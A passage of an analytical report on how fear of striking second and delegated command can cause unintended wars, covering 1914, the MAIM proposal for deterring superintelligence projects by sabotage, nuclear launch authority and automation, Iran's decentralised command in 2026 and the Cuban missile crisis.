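Russia's government first hoped to mobilise only the military districts facing Austria-Hungary, to put pressure on Vienna without threatening Berlin. Its generals objected that they had no workable plan for this, and that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a later general one and leave the country exposed to Germany. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, changed the order to a partial one that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and restored the general order the next day under pressure from his ministers and generals. Baliga and Sjöström quote the Russian military's fear of losing a European war "before we had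 time to unsheath our sword". Fear of acting second made the less provocative step look more dangerous. Russia assured Germany that the mobilisation was not directed against it, but the assurance was of little use because Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly.

Germany also had no single decision-maker. Early on 30 July its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pressed Vienna to accept mediation. Later that day Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged Vienna to mobilise against Russia at once and promised German support. The Austrian foreign minister is said to have asked who was in charge in Berlin. Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilisation on 31 July, and Germany declared war on Russia the following day.

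The historian A. J. P. Taylor called this "war by timetable", meaning that military schedules overwhelmed the politicians. On this reading, 1914 closely matches Schelling's problem. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Baliga and Sjostrom quote, argued that each continental power believed the first to strike would gain a major advantage, so even a country satisfied with the status quo would feel pressure to attack.

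The advantage was largely imaginary. Van Evera (1984) points out that machine guns, barbed wire, rapid-firing rifles and railways had all strengthened the defence, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. This resembles a common-cause error, since several general staffs shared a mistaken view of modern war, and each feared what the others might do with an advantage that none of them really had.

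The timetable reading has serious problems, however, several of which the historian Marc Trachtenberg sets out in the debate *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He argues that leaders knew what mobilisation risked. Russia and France were deceptive about Russia's military moves, which suggests that they understood how Germany might respond. The continental governments also gave remarkably little thought to what a settlement might look like. Trachtenberg does not take this as proof that they wanted war, because governments often compromise only when war seems close. Moving closer to war was therefore a way of bargaining, and those who did it accepted some danger.

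There is also evidence that some leaders thought it was a good time for war. Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and said the military had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. On the French side, General Castelnau, the army's second-highest officer, wrote at the height of the crisis that strategically France would never find a better occasion. Van Evera is right about the general mood, but Moltke himself was not confident of a quick victory. In 1905 he had predicted that a war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle".

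These are signs of *preventive* war, which Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* warns against confusing with pre-emptive war. A pre-emptive attacker expects to be attacked very soon, whereas a preventive attacker expects to be weaker years from now. A convincing promise not to attack this week could satisfy a pre-emptive attacker but would not address a preventive attacker's concern.

Trachtenberg's critics in the same debate disagree with him about who was to blame, but they do not revive the idea that the war was an accident. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, so the order in which Russia and Germany mobilised is a distraction. He says Russia and France mobilised because they believed, correctly, that war was only days away. Stephen Schuker holds that preventive thinking in Russia and France was mostly confined to soldiers with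 little political power. The National Interest's *The Great War* notes that historians now give more weight to German responsibility than to inflexible timetables.

The evidence suggests that reciprocal fear helps to explain the last few days before the war, when Russia abandoned partial mobilisation and Germany felt unable to wait. It explains much less of the preceding month, when governments knowingly took steps that might lead to a general war. To the extent that they foresaw such a war and accepted the risk, 1914 is not a clear case of inadvertent escalation. Deliberate risk-taking and fear also reinforced each other, because leaders were willing to come close to war and their military plans then left them very little time.

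### How rarely wars begin this way

Pre-emptive wars, which begin because one side fears acting second, appear to be rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began by pre-emption: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Historians dispute whether the First World War was pre-emptive. Counts that include preventive wars are far higher, but those wars have a different cause.

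This is strong evidence that mutual suspicion does not normally lead to war. Distrust between states is common, so if it usually led to pre-emptive war, such wars would be common too. A likely explanation is that the conditions in the models rarely occur together. Game Theory 101 argues more generally that the advantage of striking first is seldom large enough to outweigh the losses from war.

Striking first can also do political damage. In October 1973 Israel's leaders learned, hours in advance, that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. They decided not to strike first, largely because they feared losing American support. In the earlier illustration, suppose that blame for starting a needless war raised the loss from striking a peaceful rival from 10 to 40. The chance of an attack would then have to exceed 50 per cent, instead of 20, before striking made sense. Anything that increases the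 attacker's loss from a mistaken first strike raises this threshold, including alliances that protect only the victim.

The count of pre-emptive wars is a limited measure of danger because it leaves out crises that did not end in war. The risk depends on how many crises gave both sides a reason to strike first and how many of those ended in war. Fear can also contribute to wars that are not classed as pre-emptive. As Game Theory 101 explains, even a small advantage from striking first narrows the range of agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, so a dispute over something else is more likely to end in war.

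Wars between conventional armies are also weak evidence about controllers who have only minutes to decide. The armies of 1914 needed days or weeks to assemble, and Israel in 1973 could expect to survive the first attack. A state that might lose its leaders or its weapons within half an hour is in a worse position. Reiter's finding is a good reason to think pre-emption is unlikely in any given crisis, but a small probability still matters when a single failure could destroy several countries.

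### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose applying deterrence to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built one and kept control of it might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. Either way, they argue, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and would try to disable it before it was finished. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

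The rivals could begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. The rivals could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to physical attacks such as missile strikes, and finally to wider hostilities. Defence would be difficult. No data centre above ground can currently stop a hypersonic missile, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and bring total spending on the project to several hundred billion dollars. A government that understood this would expect to fail and so would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists and can restrain states without long treaty negotiations.

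The proposal is attractive because it would threaten machines before cities and might slow a race that could otherwise push governments to accept a high risk of losing control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the proposal but does not count it as a form of racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A nuclear state whose missiles can survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is real and still retaliate. A state that wants to prevent a superintelligence has to act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to. The arrangement itself therefore gives states a reason to fear acting second. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that merely pursuing such a breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

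It is also unclear what would count as crossing the line. AI improves by degrees, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that runs a consumer service. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. In practice, they write, a state can expect sabotage if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Because one rival is enough and each relies on its own intelligence, the unilateralist's curse applies. The more rivals a project has, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly judge it too dangerous.

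Mistaken sabotage, such as a cyberattack, does far less harm than a mistaken missile launch, but this also makes states more willing to strike first. If a needless first strike in the earlier illustration meant a loss of 2 instead of 10, a state would strike once the chance of an attack passed about 5 per cent. Mistakes would be smaller but more frequent, and the main danger would come from how the victim responded.

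The victim might also be wrong about what had happened. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage hard to detect. For the same reason, an ordinary technical failure could look like sabotage. A government that lost an expensive training run to a software bug during a crisis might conclude that its rival had begun to escalate, and retaliate.

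*Against racing to AGI* also warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Without less drastic options, states would have to choose between allowing a project and risking a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this, and think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They propose that rivals make the steps of escalation clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They also want states to develop more ways of disrupting projects by cyberattack, and to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that states are less likely to resort to missiles. Large data centres would be built far from cities. They suggest distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary ones through inspections,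 possibly by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether it complied with agreed limits. They also mention off-switches that several states would control jointly.

A shared understanding of the ladder would help a government judge how serious an attack was, but not when a project had become intolerable. It also fits poorly with covert sabotage, since a victim that doesn't know it was attacked cannot place the attack on the ladder. Inspection is the most convincing reply because it addresses the private doubts that drive the spiral, but it requires the kind of cooperation the proposal was supposed to do without. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause in AI development partly because nobody could verify it. They answer that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to open their facilities to inspection, and that espionage could supply much of the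 information until then.

It is also uncertain whether governments would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The caution that makes pre-emptive war rare would mean fewer mistaken attacks on AI projects, but it would also give an ambitious government some reason to think its rivals were bluffing.

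## How authority to act gets spread among commanders

So far this report has treated each levee board or state as a single controller. In practice, many people handle a government's weapons, and the government's rules and equipment determine how many of them could fire.

East's board, for example, meets in a town hall several miles from its levee. If only the chairman can order a blast, a flood that cuts the telephone line leaves the district unable to set off its charges. The board could instead tell its foreman in advance to fire if water covers the lower road and nobody answers at the town hall. The district could then still use its charges after a breach upstream, but a storm that blew down a telephone pole might be enough to make the foreman flood the valley.

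A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Weapon designers call this the *always/never dilemma* because many measures that serve one aim weaken the other. For example, a coded lock that stops a rebellious officer will also stop a loyal one whose superiors died before they could send the code.

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes two ways of handling the dilemma. Under *assertive* control, the centre keeps the power to fire, using locks, codes and close supervision, and accepts some risk that the weapons will fail when needed. Under *delegative* control, officers in the field can fire, and the centre relies on their training and obedience. Feaver argues that governments tend to delegate when an enemy could destroy their weapons or leaders quickly, and to use assertive control when they distrust their own officers;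 a government with both fears faces a risk it wants to avoid under either form of control.

Countries that fear losing their leadership tend to give lower commanders authority to act. If only one leader can order the use of weapons, killing that person, which strategists call *decapitation*, might be the easiest way to disarm the country. Letting others fire if the leader dies makes decapitation less useful, but it also makes each of them a controller who must judge, in the confusion of an attack, whether the conditions for acting have been met.

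### Eisenhower's instructions

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised *predelegation*, advance permission for subordinates to act under stated conditions without a further order. His officials took until late 1959 to turn this into instructions for commanders, and Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept essentially the same rules. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers, says the authorised commanders included the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles.

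A commander's authority to use nuclear weapons depended on the target, according to a 1964 White House summary published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Senior commanders could use them without consulting the president only against military targets high in the atmosphere or at sea, such as incoming bombers or a submarine about to launch missiles. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas, a commander had to try to reach the president first. If that failed, or if catastrophic defeat was imminent, he could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory. The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on the Soviet Union if it had attacked the United States and the president could not be reached.

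The conditions had gaps. A commander had to make every effort to consult the president, but only as far as was "consistent with the preservation of his command", so one who expected to be destroyed within minutes could stop trying. Burr adds that the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad. If Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

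Eisenhower was concerned that somebody might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he had the wording tightened several times. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and they had to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. Eisenhower did not want them to pass the authority down without his specific approval, for example to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

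Some of the commanders' individual orders survive in censored form. Under the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the head of Strategic Air Command could act only if he had authenticated a nuclear attack by procedures the president had approved and could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Censors have removed what he was then to do. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This left some room to correct a mistake with bombers, but missiles could not be recalled.

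Nearly all of these limits were only written rules. A commander who had armed weapons and misjudged the situation faced little physical restraint, except that other people had to carry out his order. He also decided for himself whether the president could be reached.

The arrangement was also secret. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject during the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed and never corrected the record. Predelegation can make retaliation more certain even when it is secret, but it can deter an attack on the leadership only if the attacker at least suspects it exists. How much of it remains is not public. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed.

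### Keys, codes and sealed letters

The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to handle or fire a nuclear weapon alone. In an American underground launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to do the same. How well this quorum rule protects against an unintended launch depends on whether the officers would fail independently. It works well against one officer who loses his mind, but does not help when a mistaken order arrives with the right codes, because every crew has been trained to obey it.

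In the United States, several people must agree before they turn the launch keys, but the president can order a nuclear attack alone. The officials who confirm the president's identity have no formal veto.

Two officers who conspire can still defeat a two-person rule, which is one reason for electronic locks. A *permissive action link* keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held elsewhere. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, when many of the weapons were on allied bases and lightly guarded by American troops. The locks protect weapons only if the codes stay secret. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command long kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, which the US Air Force has denied.

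The US Navy resisted locks for decades, arguing that thieves couldn't reach a submerged submarine and that a radio message carrying a code might not reach it either. Until the 1990s, the captain and several of his crew, acting together, could physically launch their missiles without anything from outside the boat. A lawful launch required a valid order, but only the crew's discipline and the number of people involved prevented an unlawful one. By about 1997 the navy had fitted its submarines with a safe holding a key the captain needs to launch. The combination arrives with the launch order.

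British missile submarines still have no lock that requires a code from outside. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four boats, with instructions in case an attack destroys the British government. A commander may open this *letter of last resort* only after concluding that the prime minister and the designated deputy are dead or unreachable. He reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The instructions may be to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or place the boat under an ally's command. He could not physically launch the missiles without the cooperation of several officers.

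Britain makes the letters' existence public but keeps their contents secret, and officials destroy them unopened when a prime minister leaves office. An attacker therefore cannot be sure that killing the government would prevent retaliation, even if the prime minister has ordered the submarines to do nothing.

### The Soviet preliminary command

Soviet leaders controlled their weapons more tightly. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that a separate organisation at first stored the warheads away from the missiles and aircraft, and released them only on the leadership's orders. Naval weapons were an exception because crews took custody of them when a ship sailed, as crews bound for Cuba did in 1962.

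Missiles in silos had to carry their warheads all the time, so the Soviet Union needed another safeguard. From the late 1960s its engineers designed a system that, Podvig writes, left the forces physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

If the Soviet early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call. The call probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and Podvig considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. If they agreed, they would send a *preliminary command*, which connected the channels that could carry a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for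 proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to retaliate. The leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single explosion, assuming it was an accident.

The preliminary command worked much like East's decision to wait for the midnight forecast. It let the leaders respond to an alarm but delay the irreversible step until they knew more, and it was meant to ensure that they could still take that step later. Podvig argues that Soviet forces were therefore not under pressure to use their weapons or lose them. One planning document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

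The first explosions might still kill the people who had to give the order. The preliminary command therefore also authorised a reserve command post to launch, but only if it detected nuclear explosions and had established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. *Perimeter*, a system of command missiles often called the Dead Hand, would help deliver the order by transmitting the launch signal to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

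Podvig finds that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode for Perimeter in the 1980s but never operated the system that way. They would have switched the mode on during a crisis and told the adversary, presumably to discourage a decapitating strike, but the idea did not win enough support among the leaders. Although popular accounts often describe Perimeter as a doomsday machine that would fire by itself, somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide.

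How much freedom that person would have had is unknown, and much of the Soviet record consists of memoirs and interviews. Russia's procedures may also have changed since. Its published doctrine now allows a launch based on reliable data that missiles are on their way, although Podvig thinks the basic operation has probably stayed the same.

The preliminary command carries a risk that its designers could reduce but not remove. If an alarm frightened the leaders into sending it, the country's missiles would become able to launch, and a second group of people would have conditional authority to launch them. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high". Protection then depended on the remaining conditions, which a faulty radar could not meet without actual explosions.

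### Iran after the death of its leader

Iran's war with the United States and Israel in 2026 shows what can happen when an attack does kill the leadership, although the weapons involved were conventional missiles and drones. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps controls Iran's ballistic missiles. In 2008 its head, Mohammad Ali Jafari, divided it into 31 provincial commands. The analyst Riboua writes that each had its own weapons stockpiles and supply lines, and authority delegated in advance. This "mosaic defence" was a response to the rapid collapse of Saddam Hussein's centralised government in Iraq in 2003.

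The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* reports that air strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the head of the Guard on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, including some that had lobbied for peace talks.

The next day Al Jazeera pressed the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about these attacks. According to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), he replied that military units were "now in fact independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He said the attacks on Oman, which had hosted talks between Iran and the United States, were "not our choice". The Jerusalem Post reports that drones hit the Omani port of Duqm that day, injuring one person in housing for foreign workers.

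On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian, one of three members of an interim leadership council, apologised to neighbouring countries. He blamed a period in which the forces were "leaderless and had to act independently", as translated in MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026). The Star (2026) reports that he suggested units had been under "fire at will" instructions.

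Officials treated other incidents differently. After Turkey reported intercepting an Iranian missile and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport, the head of Iran's armed forces denied both, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. In June, a deputy foreign minister said Iran had not deliberately targeted an American helicopter that came down over the Strait of Hormuz and that such incidents could happen unintentionally, according to Iran International's *Iran says it didn't deliberately target US chopper over Hormuz* (2026). But Araghchi defended strikes on Citibank in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates as retaliation for an attack on an Iranian bank, The Jerusalem Post reported.

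The provincial structure, the attacks and the officials' statements are well documented, but the claim that local commanders chose targets the leadership would have refused is an inference. The Associated Press's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) concluded that the Guard appeared to be picking its own targets. The Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* rejects this, noting that Iran struck several Gulf states within hours, which looks planned, and that Tehran had threatened before the war to make any conflict regional. Officials who wanted to calm the neighbours also had an obvious reason to blame isolated units.

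Both accounts could be partly right. Local commanders may have carried out a plan that the dead leaders had approved, with nobody above them to tell them to spare Oman now. In that case the strikes were predelegated rather than unauthorised, and the failure was that the government could no longer change the plan. The text of the general instructions would settle much of this, but Iran does not appear to have published it.

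The attacks were difficult to stop. Pezeshkian said the council decided on 6 March to order the forces not to attack neighbouring countries unless attacks came from their territory. Early the next day, missiles and drones disrupted flights at Dubai's main airport, and Saudi Arabia said it had destroyed drones heading for a major oil field. The order may simply have taken some hours to reach the forces. But after Pezeshkian apologised, a spokesman for the armed forces said Iran had hit only countries that gave America space to attack it, which sounded more like a defence of the strikes than a promise to end them.

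The Associated Press notes that the Guard had answered only to Khamenei. The attack that triggered the advance instructions therefore also killed the person best able to withdraw them. Eisenhower's rule that delegated authority ends when a successor can be reached would help here only if the commanders accepted the successor.

Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) reports that Michael Connell, of the Center for Naval Analyses, had warned that the reform could cause unintended escalation, particularly in the Persian Gulf. Experts interviewed by RFE/RL thought poor coordination and navigation errors might explain hits on hotels and shopping malls.

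However, the delegation seems to have achieved its own purpose. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) compares the 2026 war with the one in June 2025, when Israel also killed many senior Iranian commanders. Iran had not fully implemented the mosaic system then, and its salvoes became smaller and less coordinated over time. In 2026 it lost even more of its leadership but kept attacking on several fronts. An enemy has less reason to kill the leaders if it knows that doing so will not stop the missiles.

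The comparison does not isolate the effect of delegation. According to the journal's article, the 2025 attack was a surprise, whereas an American build-up gave Iran time to prepare for the 2026 war. Jafari's system was also built mainly to resist a land invasion. One of RFE/RL's experts thought dispersed units would be harder to destroy but would do less damage, because they could not combine their fire.

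Dispersed command also makes a country's actions harder for its opponents to interpret. In *Constrained Shield*, Little (2026), an officer at US Central Command, warns that Iranian military activity "is not unitary". Little interprets moves by the regular army, the Artesh, mostly as signs of territorial defence, and moves by the Revolutionary Guard as more likely to signal deliberate escalation. An opponent that assumes Tehran ordered every launch may retaliate for one that Tehran did not order.

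Delegation did not bring Iran victory or a quick end to the war. Croucher (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that by November the two sides had settled into a frozen conflict, with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. Riboua accepts that the Islamic Republic survived but doubts whether it can still direct all the forces fighting in its name.

### Handing the decision to a machine

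Automation seems to help a government that fears both decapitation and its own officers, since a computer can retaliate after the leaders die and will not stage a coup. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses decided in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". Their reason, according to an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* excerpted by CNAS (2019), was that American leaders had less and less time to respond to an attack. One reasonable argument is that such a system could even calm a crisis, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow has less need to launch on an uncertain warning.

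Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry about a more aggressive use of automation. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. A leader could make the threat more believable by switching on a computer programmed to launch without weighing the consequences, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the car to show that he can't swerve.

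*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments that tested the idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

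In a sample of 800 members of the British public, people put the chance of a Russian launch about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated, and the share strongly opposed to crossing Russia's line rose from 11 to 20 per cent. A second sample of about 1,060 members of the public also found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, 117 members of the British parliament put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

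The effects are modest, and the scenario made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would be unlikely to show its rivals the program, and could bluff. Still, the results show that a reckless leader might see something to gain.

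The imagined system is also much more dangerous than Perimeter was. Perimeter's operators would have waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, whereas the system in the experiments fires when its sensors detect conventional missiles or aircraft, so one wrong detection would be enough to make it fire. Schwartz and Horowitz list malfunctions, hacking and people's tendency to trust computers too much among the reasons that NATO countries should not build such systems. They recommend forces that can survive a first strike, which would weaken the defensive case for automation. They also recommend a legally binding ban, although they concede that verifying compliance might be impossible.

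### What the United States and China have said

The closest thing to a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons is an affirmation from November 2024. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) notes that the official Chinese summary echoed this wording. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign a non-binding declaration with similar language at a summit in Seoul, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

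Pranay Vaddi was working on arms control at the White House when the two governments included the same sentence in their summaries of a meeting. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he counts this as a success but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The American policy of 2022 promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, while the shared sentence covers only the decision itself. Neither government has said how the other could check that it was keeping its word.

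The statement's standing is now somewhat unclear. In May 2026 Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) urged Donald Trump and Xi to reaffirm it. In September the two agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on the subject in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in China in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. That would be broader than the 2024 sentence, but VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's text of the agreement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward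 Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

Russia has the best-known history of semi-automated launch, but according to Schwartz and Horowitz it has made no pledge of its own to keep humans in control. Even if it did, the 2024 wording would forbid very little of what governments have built. An officer in a reserve command post who decides to launch after losing contact with Moscow is a human in control, and so is a British captain with a sealed letter, even if all either of them knows about the war came from a machine.

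## Separate commands in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 several officers took dangerous steps that neither the American nor the Soviet government had ordered. In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, Glaeser (2025) argues that President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev each lost some control of their own forces while assuming that the other kept control of his. Each therefore risked mistaking a local officer's decision for a move by the opposing government.

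The sociologist Glaeser attributes this loss of control to changes that occur when soldiers leave their barracks for the field. In peacetime they follow regulations, have reliable links to headquarters and think about promotion. When war is close, they think about survival, pay more attention to the officers beside them than to distant superiors, and have to apply old orders to new circumstances. Glaeser considers these effects predictable and objects to calling them accidents.

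The crisis began when American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, which took effect two days later, and American forces prepared to invade if the blockade failed. Khrushchev offered on 26 October to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The two leaders settled on these terms on 28 October but kept the Turkish part secret. Several of the worst incidents happened on 27 October, while Kennedy was considering the offers.

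Glaeser's claim fits Kennedy's side better than Khrushchev's. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of historians' findings, Morgan (2023) notes that after an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed in 1961, Khrushchev thought Kennedy was too weak to control his own military and intelligence services. Khrushchev therefore had some reason to doubt that Kennedy had ordered every American move.

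### The bomber alert

American forces used a scale of defence conditions, or DEFCONs, running from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war was imminent. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 6830 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Certain Military Commands* reproduces the order of 21 October that set DEFCON 3 worldwide, effective when Kennedy announced the blockade. Strategic Air Command then moved to DEFCON 2. Burr reports in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* that by 24 October the command had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to strike Soviet targets. At any moment 65 armed bombers were in the air.

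Accounts conflict over who approved Strategic Air Command's move to DEFCON 2. Wright (2015) says in *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the command had the authority to make the move without the president's approval and did so, and that Kennedy was reportedly furious. Pentagon papers in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* contradict part of this account. On 22 October Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, proposed a "maximum readiness posture" by noon the next day. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, postponed it until the blockade took effect, and the Joint Chiefs then sent the order to Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command.

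The Pentagon's senior civilians probably knew as well. The National Security Archive's companion collection, *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), includes notes by the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, which suggest that on 21 October officials were already discussing whether to order DEFCON 2 or 3. The next day Gilpatric and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, talked with the Joint Chiefs about readying the bomber force. Power was therefore carrying out an order when he raised the alert, although it is unclear from these papers whether Kennedy personally approved it.

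Power broadcast an alert message on unscrambled radio channels, according to the history blog JFK+50's *Cuban Missile Crisis Day 9* (2013). Writers usually attribute this choice to Power alone, but anyone in Moscow who heard the message could easily have taken it for a warning from Kennedy. Burr and Kimball (2022) report in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that the Soviet Union also raised its readiness, though not as far.

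Other commands went on with plans they had made before the crisis. Wright reports that on 26 October an American crew in California test-fired a long-range missile on schedule, without Kennedy's knowledge, although other missiles at the same base had just received nuclear warheads. He thinks Soviet monitors might have mistaken the test for the start of an attack. A State Department official got a satellite launch from Florida postponed from 24 October because the rocket would head towards the Soviet Union at a sensitive moment, but it was launched on 27 October, an even more sensitive day. Wright adds that the head of Britain's bomber force extended an unrelated exercise and brought his aircraft to 15 minutes' readiness without asking his government. An observer in Moscow could have seen these separate decisions as parts of one plan.

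### Two U-2 flights

On 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft battery in eastern Cuba tracked a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to shoot down U-2s because he feared escalating the crisis. Glaeser adds that the Soviet commander in Cuba, Issa Pliyev, had told his officers not to fire without his explicit confirmation. But Pliyev was ill and nobody could reach him, so his deputy, Stepan Grechko, authorised the shot that killed Anderson.

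The officers had spent a sleepless night waiting for an American invasion. They had learned in training that bombers usually follow a reconnaissance plane, and they worried that Anderson's photographs would guide the attack. Morgan reports that the Soviet defence minister later called the decision "too hasty" but that nobody was punished. Cold War International History Project writers also give Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, a central role in that day's decisions about anti-aircraft fire, so the pressure to shoot may not have come only from Soviet officers.

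Officials in Washington could not explain why Moscow would shoot down a plane just as it was offering a deal, and many of Kennedy's advisers concluded that Khrushchev's offer no longer held. Kennedy had earlier said that the United States would answer a shootdown by attacking the battery responsible, and his military advisers now urged him to do so. He declined, even though he too appears to have assumed that the order came from the Kremlin, when in fact Khrushchev had not wanted the attack.

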